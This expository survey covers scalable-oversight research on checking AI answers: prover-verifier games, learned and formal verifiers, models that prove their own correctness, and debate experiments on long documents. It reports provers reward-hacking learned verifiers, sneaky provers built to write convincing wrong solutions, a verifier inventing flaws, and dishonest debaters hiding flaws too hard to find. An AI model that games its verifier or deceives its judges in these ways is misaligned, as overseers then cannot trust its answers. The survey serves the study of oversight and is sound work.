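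In their version of the game, Kim and Lee first train a solver for correctness alone and then freeze it. A faithful translator rewrites the solver's working as a clear solution and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator receives the correct answer and writes a convincing solution that ends in a different answer. The verifier scores both kinds of solution as before.

Completeness now means that the verifier accepts the translator's solution if it is correct, but the translator is no longer responsible for solving the problem. Kim and Lee prove that when the verifier moves first, the game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator keeps the solver's answers and the verifier is complete and sound. The proof makes similar assumptions about unlimited translators and a perfect verifier.

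For each problem and role, the translator writes four solutions. In the reward below, v′ is a solution's score after normalizing the four scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Solution | Reward |
|---|---|
| Faithful translator changes the solver's answer, or sneaky translator gives the correct one | −2 |
| Answer fits the role, score at or below average | −2 |
| Sneaky, incorrect, score above average | v′ |
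| Faithful, solver was right, score above average | v′ |
| Faithful, solver was wrong, score above average | −v′ |

The last row is meant to discourage convincing explanations of the solver's mistakes, but it does so only weakly. With four solutions, v′ can't exceed about 1.73, so even the most convincing explanation of a wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than the −2 for an unconvincing one. The translator gets the highest reward by being slightly more convincing than average.

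Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translators and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Prover from the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so its accuracy had to be almost the same as the solver's. It matters more whether its solutions are easier to check, but Kim and Lee ran no human study. They report only that the translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured.

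One of their examples suggests that this isn't enough. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. By round 8, the faithful translator gave yesterday's figure as 42 and today's as 3 × 42 = 126, then wrote "Answer: 168" without showing the addition, which its round 0 version had included. The sneaky translator wrote the same two steps and ended with 126. The two solutions differ mainly in their last line, so a reader has to do the addition to know which is right.

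The solver was also wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator nearly always kept those answers. Readers would therefore often see a tidy explanation for a wrong answer. Without a human study, it is unclear how often they would notice.

The 22.3% for the ordinary game is also a poor measure of the tax. The prover had to start writing its final solution immediately, while the translator could draw on the solver's working. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this lack of prior reasoning could be another main cause of the gap. They also changed several details of Kirchner and colleagues' method to speed it up, such as giving the sneaky prover the correct answer, and stopped in round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. A fairer test would give the ordinary prover a private scratchpad and have people judge both models' solutions.

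### Provers that exploit a learned verifier

Both versions of the game need problems with known answers, because the verifier learns from solutions marked correct or incorrect and the prover's reward depends on whether its answer is right. Kirchner and colleagues hope a model trained on subjects with known answers will also write legible solutions in subjects without them, but they trained on only one dataset and couldn't test this.

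Kirchner and colleagues also tested using the verifier's score alone as the prover's reward. The prover eventually found solutions that scored highly but were mostly incorrect, and its accuracy fell below 20%. Researchers call this reward hacking, or "goodharting", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. Kirchner and colleagues then added these solutions to the verifier's training examples and repeated the process. The prover generally took longer to find exploits in later rounds, but people didn't become noticeably better at judging the solutions, a finding that also comes from the flawed pilot. Retraining the verifier still required an answer key.

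When a task has no final answer to compare, a developer needs another source of labels. This is common with mathematical proofs, where the task is often to prove a given statement. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored. The verifier reads a proof, lists its flaws and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor errors or 0 for a serious error. They then used its scores as the reward for training a proof-writing model.

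The verifier also learned to exploit its reward, which depended on predicting the mathematicians' score. It could give a bad proof the right low score while inventing the flaws it listed. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the listed flaws were real and justified the score. The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores.

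The proof writer also has to assess its own proof. Its reward, when the format is right, is

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score × quality of its own analysis).

If the model writes a worthless proof and claims it is perfect, it earns nothing. If it admits the flaw and describes it well, it earns 0.24. If the proof is correct and the model says so, it earns 1. The model therefore has a reason to look for errors before it finishes.

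As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder to find, so people took longer to label them. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and a vote across meta-verifier runs decided whether the flaws it reported were real. If the vote upheld enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a real flaw, the proof counted as correct. The researchers dropped unclear cases or sent them to human experts. In the last two training iterations, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

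Repeating the verifier's analysis works well against flaws that it sometimes misses. If each analysis had an independent 10% chance of catching a flaw, 64 analyses would catch it 99.9% of the time. Repetition doesn't help with flaws that the verifier always misses, which are the ones a proof writer trained on its scores would learn to exploit. Scores from the same verifier can't reveal this problem, so the best evidence comes from human marking, which suggests that systematic exploits didn't ruin the final system's proofs. Mathematicians judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They also gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

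This training used no sneaky prover, and the final model both writes and checks the proofs. The results therefore show that a learned verifier can help a model write correct proofs when no answer key exists, but not that a weaker model or a hurried person could check those proofs.

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning (2025)* examines in theory whether a learner could find a sound verifier, one that never accepts a wrong proof, from correct proofs alone. Suppose there is a finite list of candidate verifiers, one of which is sound and accepts all the correct proofs in the training set. The learner discards every candidate that rejects any of those proofs, then accepts a new proof only if all the remaining candidates accept it. Because the sound candidate remains, the combined verifier is also sound. It may reject some correct proofs, but fewer as the training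 set grows. A developer can't list all the verifiers that a neural network might become, so this is far from a training method for language models.

### Learned and formal verifiers for code

Hammond and Adam-Day tested several kinds of game on Python programs, with GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The verifier had to judge whether a program met a description in ordinary English. For each programming task, the researchers took two working solutions and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one. The typical bug changed seven characters.

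All the games did better than a verifier trained without a prover, but only modestly. The largest gains in accuracy, about 11%, came from games in which the verifier could question the prover over several rounds. Part of that gain may reflect a weak baseline, because the training used only examples that the verifier had judged correctly, which made an already cautious verifier reject even more programs. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced the verifier's guess with the true label in some examples, the verifier trained alone became much more accurate.

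For some programs, a developer does not need a learned verifier. *Propose, Solve, Verify (2025)* trains a model to write code along with a proof that the code meets a formal specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Verus, an existing tool, checks these proofs for programs written in a subset of the programming language Rust. If Verus accepts a program, the program meets the specification, so the model cannot use persuasive writing to get a faulty program accepted.

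The specification can still be wrong or incomplete. If it only requires a sorting program to return a list in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Many tasks also have no formal specification. Hammond and Adam-Day designed their experiment for cases where writing one is impractical, so the verifier has to judge whether a program matches the English description.

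## Can a model prove its answer when it gives it?

Verus checks each program separately, so a user whose program passes doesn't need to know how often the model succeeds on others. The results for most of the other schemes so far are averages. A model that gets 90% of its test questions right may still be wrong about the one a user has just asked, and a high grounding score has the same limitation. To verify a single answer, someone has to run the check when the model gives it and know how often that check can pass a false answer.

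### A fixed verifier and a trained prover

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, keep the verifier of classical interactive proofs and train only the prover. Their verifier, V, is an ordinary program that a person writes for one kind of question. The model answers, V puts a fixed number of queries to it, and V then accepts or rejects. The person who writes V has to prove two things about it:

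- **Completeness:** some honest prover can always get V to accept the right answer.
- **Soundness:** for every question, every wrong answer and every prover, V accepts with probability at most s.

Soundness holds even against a prover that has unlimited computing power and has read V's code. It is a property of V, so it doesn't depend on which model gives the answer or on any test set. Only the model's success rate is an average, which Amit and colleagues call verifiability. It is the share of questions on which the model gives an answer that V accepts. A model with verifiability β answers at least β − s of the questions correctly.

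Their example is the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. The GCD of 212 and 159 is 53. The model proves this by supplying the numbers 1 and −1, because 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. V checks this equation and checks that 53 divides both 212 and 159.

Both checks are necessary. The answer 1 also divides 212 and 159, but it has no proof because every sum of this kind is a multiple of 53. The answer 106 has a sum (2 × 212 − 2 × 159) but doesn't divide 159. Only the GCD passes both checks, so s is zero.

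### Learning to produce the proof

Amit and colleagues train the model in two ways. One is Transcript Learning, in which the model learns to reproduce, token by token, the prover's side of exchanges where V accepted an honest prover. For the GCD, the proofs come from an extended version of Euclid's algorithm.

If proofs are hard to find, it may be possible to create training examples by choosing a proof first and building the question from it. For example, finding the prime factors of p − 1 for a given large prime p is generally hard. It is much easier to choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such data may learn patterns specific to how the data was generated instead of a general skill.

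If the objective is concave, Transcript Learning provably reaches a given level of verifiability with a number of examples that grows as the square of the proof's length. Neural networks generally don't have concave objectives, so the proof generally doesn't cover them.

The second method, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, needs no ready-made proofs. The model gives an answer and attempts a proof. The training software then runs V and updates the model only if V accepts. A model that never succeeds learns nothing, so Amit and colleagues start with a model that has already had some Transcript Learning.

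They tested both on a very small model (6.3 million parameters) with numbers up to 10,000:

| Training | Right answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In the last row, the training examples included the first steps of Euclid's algorithm before each proof. Training on them also took far less compute than training with verifier feedback, which ran for more than a month on one GPU. The models proved some answers that require more steps than the examples showed, so they had learned more than how to carry out those steps.

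An accepted proof shows that the answer is right, but a rejection can be very weak evidence that it's wrong. In the second row, V rejected 39.7% of the answers, and in about 97% of those cases the model had given the correct GCD but couldn't prove it. Even in the last row, about two-thirds of the rejected answers were right.

Any computer can calculate a GCD without a language model. Each new kind of question needs its own verifier and, in these experiments, would need its own model too.

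### Checks that users can repeat

Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which is now common, as an implementation of their second method. According to *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), training on automatically checkable outcomes has become the dominant approach in the later stages of training, while work that uses program verifiers directly is newer and there is less of it.

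If the training reward comes from comparing answers with an answer key, users can't repeat the check on a new question because they have no key for it. A program verifier needs only the program, its proof and the specification, so users can run it on every answer.

### Protocols with a learned verifier

Most questions have no hand-written verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day study what happens when the verifier is a neural network that has to learn which questions to ask. They place the earlier schemes and their own in one family:

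| Protocol | Provers | Rounds | Problems an ideal version can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game of Anil and colleagues | 1 | 2 | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | 2 | 2 | MA |
| Debate | 2 | many | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | 1 | many | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof with two provers | 2 | many | NEXP |

PSPACE contains the same problems as the class IP from the first section. NEXP is larger still and allows proofs of exponential length. A second prover adds this power because the verifier can compare the two provers' answers. The provers can agree on a story beforehand but can't communicate during the questioning. Hammond and Adam-Day also describe zero-knowledge versions, in which the verifier learns only whether the claim is true. A company might use one to stop customers from using its model's answers to copy the model.

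As the previous section mentioned, Hammond and Adam-Day score both players on the claim that the verifier judges worst:

verifier's loss = worst error on true claims + worst error on false claims

prover's loss = worst error on true claims − worst error on false claims.

The prover gains whenever the verifier accepts a claim, true or false. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that if the verifier commits to its strategy first, the approximate equilibria are exactly the valid proof systems, meaning those whose rates of rejecting true claims and accepting false ones add up to less than 1. With two provers, the result must also account for the plans they make together beforehand.

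Training may not reach such an equilibrium. A finite dataset may not include the claim on which the verifier does worst, and the verifier has to anticipate how the prover will adapt. Hammond and Adam-Day propose adding an adversary that searches for the worst claims and letting the prover learn faster than the verifier. They left some of these methods out of their experiments, and they say their results don't guarantee safety.

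### What several rounds added

In the first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two small networks of about ten points were the same apart from their labels. Hammond and Adam-Day made the verifier too weak to solve this alone, but it could pick a random point in one network and query the prover for the matching point in the other.

With one prover and several rounds, the verifier learned to judge valid cases almost perfectly. Debate, the two-prover version, and Anil and colleagues' game brought no improvement. The verifier can't ask questions in Anil and colleagues' game, and Hammond and Adam-Day think the questioning strategy is harder to learn with two provers. The two-prover version is the strongest in theory, as the table above shows, so theoretical power was a poor predictor of what these networks could learn.

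In the Python bug-finding experiment from the previous section, Hammond and Adam-Day also ran the trained models ten times on each test case and counted the cases the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols did much better on this measure than a verifier trained alone, and the two-prover version did best. Every protocol's score improved, especially debate's, when some training examples used the true label instead of the verifier's guess.

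This count is closer than average accuracy to a guarantee for each answer, since repeating the check can't help with a program that fools the verifier every time. But it covers only the provers in the experiment and the programs in the test set. The soundness guarantee from Amit and colleagues covers every prover and every question, which is possible because their verifier isn't learned.

### A person as the verifier

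Zhang and colleagues use a person as the verifier and allow for that person making mistakes. In the schedule example from the first section, the organiser checks one of the J requirements at random in each round. If the schedule has a conflict, each check catches it with probability at least 1/J, and one failed check ends the review.

With J = 10, a bad schedule passes n checks with probability at most 0.9ⁿ. This bound is 5.2% after 28 checks and 4.7% after 29, so keeping the error at or below 5% requires 29 passed checks.

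The organiser could instead check all ten requirements once and be certain. This also takes fewer checks for longer lists, because reaching 5% always takes about three random checks per requirement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a complete check would settle their example of 100 requirements. Random checking would need 332 passed checks if the organiser carries out each one correctly 90% of the time.

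Random checks are useful when any one of them is likely to reveal an error. Suppose an LLM claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers (matrices) A and B gives C. The reviewer can multiply both sides by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. If C has even one wrong entry, the two sides will differ at least half of the time. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, a wrong C has at most a 1/32 chance, or about 3%, of passing five such checks, each with a new random column.

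### Why the reviewer can stop at any time

Zhang and colleagues keep a running evidence score that starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by q, the highest probability that a false claim passes a check, and a failed check sets the score to zero. The reviewer accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the permitted error. For a permitted error of 5%, the threshold is 20. In the schedule example, q is 0.9, so each pass multiplies the score by about 1.11.

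If the claim is false, the score grows by a factor of 1/q with probability at most q and otherwise drops to zero, so its expected value never rises above 1. Because the score is also never negative, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however long the review lasts. This bounds the chance of ever accepting the false claim, even if the LLM adapts its replies to everything the reviewer has asked.

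The reviewer can also follow up suspicions, as long as each round keeps a fixed chance of a random draw. If that chance is one half and J = 10, each check is guaranteed only a 1/20 chance of catching a conflict, and the number of passes needed rises from 29 to 59.

### Why more checks endanger true claims

Suppose the reviewer carries out a check correctly with probability at least c. Zhang and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every botched check gives the wrong result. For a false claim, this raises q to 1 − c(1 − q). They also assume that a true claim fails any check to which the LLM gives an inadequate reply. If a is the lowest probability of an adequate reply, a true claim passes n checks with probability at least (ac)ⁿ.

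For ten requirements and an LLM that always replies adequately, this gives:

| Checks carried out correctly | Passes needed for 5% | True schedules accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29 | 100% |
| 99% | 29 | 75% |
| 95% | 31 | 20% |
| 90% | 32 | 3% |

The last column is a lower bound, and a real reviewer's mistakes would often do no harm. But to guarantee that 90% of true schedules pass all 29 checks, the reviewer could get at most about one check in 275 wrong.

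In the matrix example, the targets are at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim and at least a 90% chance of accepting a true one. Under the assumed rates of human error, exactly five checks meet both targets. With four, the chance of accepting a false claim is 6.5%, and with six, the chance of accepting a true one falls below 90%. Multiplying the matrices directly misses the first target, at 6.2%, because a person may make a mistake in the longer calculation. But direct multiplication meets both targets if Zhang and colleagues halve its assumed mental load, so the comparison depends on the assumptions.

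Nobody has measured c for real reviewers. An average from a user study wouldn't be enough, because c has to hold for every reply, including one that is accurate but confusingly laid out.

The 5% is the chance of accepting a claim that is false, which can differ greatly from the chance that an accepted claim is false. If 90 of 100 schedules have conflicts, the review may accept 4.5 of those on average. If it also accepts 7.5 of the ten good ones, more than a third of the schedules it accepts have conflicts. The bound also applies only to one review of one fixed claim. If a user keeps asking for new schedules until one passes, and the first ten are all bad, the chance that the review accepts one of them could be 40%.

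### Simulations with models on both sides

Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one LLM, the prover, answers a question and a second, the verifier, reviews the answer. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it or challenge its weakest part. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a harder collection from which they used 513 multiple-choice questions. The table gives the share of the prover's first answers that the verifier accepted unchanged.

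| Questions | Prover and verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 (67%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 (54%) | 2 of 45 (4%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 109 of 190 (57%) | 3 of 8 |
| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 (25%) | 134 of 417 (32%) |
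| HLE | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 (73%) | 110 of 298 (37%) |

On GPQA Diamond, acceptance was a useful sign that an answer was right for the first two pairs. With Sonnet and Haiku, 93.5% of the answers accepted unchanged were right, compared with 51.1% of the rest. On HLE, acceptance was useless for the same pair because Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. Only 15% of the answers it accepted unchanged were right. The GPT and Gemini pair did better on HLE, at 59%, but about four in ten of those answers were still wrong.

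Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer on each GPQA Diamond question. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these defences, or 9.1% when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model, but this difference could be chance. Haiku accepted 15% of the mistakes Sonnet made without being told to. One likely reason for the higher rate is that Sonnet makes these mistakes mostly on hard questions, where Haiku is also weak, but 47 mistakes are too few to be sure.

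These verifiers chose their own challenges and kept no evidence score, so the 5% bound doesn't apply to them. The HLE results show that it can't apply, because a model's chance of catching an error in an answer is unknown when the model doesn't understand the question.

### What an exact check could cover in a document

The answer "the notice is too late" in the supplier contract combines several claims, and only some have an exact test.

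| Claim | Test | Exact? |
|---|---|---|
| The contract requires notice "within ten working days" | Search the contract for the quoted words | Yes |
| The letter came 15 working days after the buyer found the defect | Find both dates and count on an agreed calendar | Yes, if the file records both dates |
| 15 is more than 10 | Arithmetic | Yes |
| The clause covers this kind of defect | Read the clause and judge | No |
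| Nothing else in the file extends the limit | Read the whole file and judge | No |

A search for a quotation is sound in the same way as the GCD check, because no prover, however persuasive, can make it find words that aren't there. But it shows only that the words occur. A real quotation can come from a clause about something else, and Zhang and colleagues note that checking a source doesn't show that the source is correct. A person or model still has to judge from the passage's meaning whether it supports the answer, and nobody has a bound on how often a clever prover could mislead that judge.

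Whenever Arthur abstains, he claims that the file does not contain the answer, which is the hardest claim to prove. A single quotation can prove that a file contains a deadline but not that it lacks one. Searching for the word "deadline" is exact but misses a clause that says "within ten working days".

Drawing pages at random doesn't solve this either. If only one page in a 200-page file contains the deadline, a reader would need 598 random draws to cut the chance of missing it to 5%, so reading the whole file once is quicker. Even a full read can fail if the answer depends on two pages together, such as a definition and the clause that uses it. A 200-page file has 19,900 pairs of pages.

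However, the claim can easily be refuted by quoting one clause that settles the question. An abstention would therefore deserve more trust if a second model had searched for such a clause and would have been rewarded for finding one.

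## How does debate differ, and what has it achieved on questions about documents?

In debate, two models defend opposing answers to the same question. Each earns a reward only if the judge sides with it, so each gains by finding what the other left out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models on questions too hard for a person to judge directly.

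In a debate, two models see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Debate is mainly a training tool. After training, a model can answer without debating, since it has been rewarded for answers it can defend.

Suppose the question is whether the buyer's notice came too late under the supplier contract. One debater says it did and quotes the ten-day limit. The other says it came in time and quotes an amendment that extends the limit to twenty days. The first then quotes the amendment's last line, which restricts it to refrigerated goods, and points out that the delivery was office chairs. If the second has no answer, the judge can decide after reading three short quotations.

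Each debater gives only its best reply to the last point, so the debate follows a single path through the possible arguments and leaves out many others the file may contain. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. The best opening move depends on every possible continuation, but one game between two strong players is still evidence about which move was better.

Debate works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues call this
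 their central claim and treat it as an empirical question. They add that debaters can reveal small parts of a document that is too long for the judge to read, but the judge has to know that those parts are genuine.

### What each judge reads

The judges in the three main schemes would see quite different things if they had to decide about the same contract:

| Judge | What it reads | What it decides |
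|---|---|---|
| Arthur | One copy of the contract with some clauses hidden, either by Merlin or by Morgana | The answer, or abstention |
| Verifier in a prover-verifier game | One written solution, such as "The limit is ten days and the letter came after 15, so it was too late" | How likely the solution is to be correct |
| Debate judge | Both answers, the quotations for each and the rebuttals | Which debater wins |

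Unlike Arthur, a debate judge can learn about a missing clause from the opposing debater, if that debater finds it. But the verdict then depends on how well each debater argues, and the judge normally has to pick one of two answers.

In the document experiments described below, one of the two answers was always right, so these experiments don't test whether debate can reveal that a text doesn't settle a question. A debate could cover this case if one side argued for abstaining.

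### What perfect debaters could settle

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory. Let H be the judge, a program that runs in polynomial time, and let q be a yes-or-no question. The range of questions that H can settle grows with the number of statements:

- With no help, H computes H(q) directly, which covers the class P.
- With one written proof x, the answer is "yes" if some x makes H(q, x) accept. This is NP.
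- With a proof x and a reply y, the answer is "yes" if there is an x that H accepts whatever y the opponent chooses.

Each further statement in a debate adds another quantifier, either "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle every question in PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are up to 2³⁰ (about a billion). She also gives the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts is wrong, and Bob names it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 30 splits, a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. With a little arithmetic and one primality test, the judge can catch any false total, provided Bob always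 picks a half whose count is wrong.

As described in the first section, a single prover can also settle every PSPACE question if the verifier asks enough random questions. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* what a second prover adds. The single-prover result requires a computation that can be written out completely in mathematical terms, but many real tasks also call for an expert's judgement or a web search. Theorists treat these as an oracle, a black box that answers queries but whose workings nobody can see. The debate result still holds when the computation can consult an oracle, but the standard single-prover result doesn't.

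The only experiment in the 2018 paper used images of handwritten digits. Two debaters tried to convince a classifier that could see only a few pixels. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

### When judges could skim the story

Most experiments with debate about documents use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The first results were negative.

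In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for either the right answer to a question about a story or a tempting wrong one. Each argument was up to 500 characters long and came with one to three snippets from the story. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the snippets for both answers, and some saw the story, the snippets and the arguments.

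Snippets made the judges more accurate, and the group that saw snippets without arguments did best. In a later survey, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments didn't help because each writer worked separately, so neither side pointed out the flaws in the other's case.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) tested this in a second experiment, which added written rebuttals. The 16 judges now had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. With the story and snippets, they got 74.8% of the questions right and 17.5% wrong. With arguments and rebuttals as well, they got 72.2% right and 20.7% wrong. When the judges had a stronger reason to abstain, the rate of wrong answers was about 13% either way. None of these differences between judges with and without arguments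 was statistically significant.

These judges could look up passages themselves, and the comparison group already had snippets people had chosen to support each answer. The experiments therefore tested whether arguments help someone who already has good evidence, not whether debate can get an expert to reveal that evidence.

### When judges could not see it

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* by not letting the judges read the story. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could read it and show the judges short quotations, which the software highlighted so that judges knew they were genuine. Judges could ask questions. They gave a probability for each answer after every round and decided when to end the debate.

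The study compared debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues for an assigned answer and the judge questions that expert. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. A consultant could write twice as much as each debater, to keep the amount of argument and quotation per round the same.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran a similar test with language models as the debaters and consultants. The software marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the story exactly, and the researchers told the judges to trust only verified quotations. The debates lasted three rounds. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used a second prompt to pick the one most likely to persuade the judge.

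| Experiment | Experts | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. A model judge that could read the whole story got 92.5% right, so debate closed roughly 60% of the gap between a model that knew nothing about the story and that judge.

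Debate did no better than consultancy in the second row, probably because GPT-4 argued badly. It quoted less than half as much per round as the human experts, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the mistaken verdicts in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent can present it.

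Debate also needed little text. Human debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average, and human consultancies revealed 5.8%. But both took a lot of the judge's time. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who stopped immediately at 50% would score −1. Human debates averaged −0.89, but the other three settings averaged between −1.16 and −1.24, so judges in those settings would have scored better on average by stopping immediately at 50%.

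Judges' confidence was a useful but imperfect guide to their accuracy. When judges of human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, discarding verdicts given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges got 94% of those right. Discarding these verdicts is a form of abstention, although it reflects the judge's doubts about the debate rather than missing information in the document.

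### Persuasion and quotations

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. In debate, more persuasive models led to more accurate verdicts, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the extra skill. Verdicts in consultancy became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. This suggests that training a model with the judge's approval as the reward can make its answers more truthful if an opponent is present and less truthful if there isn't one.

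However, choosing the best of 16 drafts applies much weaker pressure than training. Kirchner and colleagues found that long training against a learned verifier can uncover mistakes that a short search misses. Khan and colleagues' model judges favoured longer arguments, often changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, and sometimes accepted quotations marked as unverified. Word limits and judging each debate in both orders reduced the first two problems. The debaters were also ordinary chat models that tended to be honest, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive ones.

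Another test separated the effect of quotations from that of arguments. A model judge's verdicts were most accurate when the experts could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. This fits the earlier finding that snippets helped crowdworkers and arguments didn't. The opponent may still be essential, because a debater trying to win has a reason to find the passage that the other side would leave out.

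Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates with verified evidence. Without verification, the debater arguing for the wrong answer could invent a different story, and a judge who hasn't read the real one couldn't tell.

### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also found that debate beat consultancy, but they warn that consultancy is probably a weak baseline. The consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes it a much less reliable adviser than most models would be. If a deployed model were right 90% of the time, a user who accepted all its answers would be right more often than the judges in any row of the table above. The experiments measure how well judges tell right answers from wrong ones when both are equally likely, an ability that is most useful on the 10% of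 answers the model gets wrong.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also supports the concern about one-sided advice. It reports on conversations in which language models tried to change people's minds. When people had little confidence in their first answer, the models persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. People usually ask a model about things they are unsure of, so they are often in the more vulnerable group.

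In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with a fairer baseline, a form of consultancy in which a model argues for the answer it actually gave. In their debates, a second model, the critic, reads that answer and says whether it agrees. They tested this on programming problems and visual puzzles, where the judge could see the whole task, so the critic had no hidden evidence to reveal.

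The critic helped in three of the five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as the judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash. In those three, the score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, rose by 7 to 16 points. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted. In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge often summarised the critic's objections without checking them.

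Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. They also found that later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one independent critique provided most of the benefit. They didn't train any models in this experiment, so rebuttals might still matter in training.

### Arguments with a flaw that is too hard to find

The PSPACE result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Suppose that in the prime-counting debate, Bob knows from a reliable table that Alice's total is wrong, but he can't count the primes in each half himself. He then has to guess at each step which half contains the error. If he picks a half with a true count, Alice can defend it honestly and win. If Alice can always confine the error to one half, Bob's chance of guessing correctly 30 times in a row is about one in a billion.

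A dishonest debater can give an argument with a flaw that is very hard to find, and the honest debater can only say that there must be one somewhere. A dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument, so the judge can't tell the two cases apart. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

This problem is less likely when the answer to a question about a document depends on a few quotations, because the opponent can read the same clauses. It is more likely when the answer depends on how hundreds of cross-referenced definitions interact.

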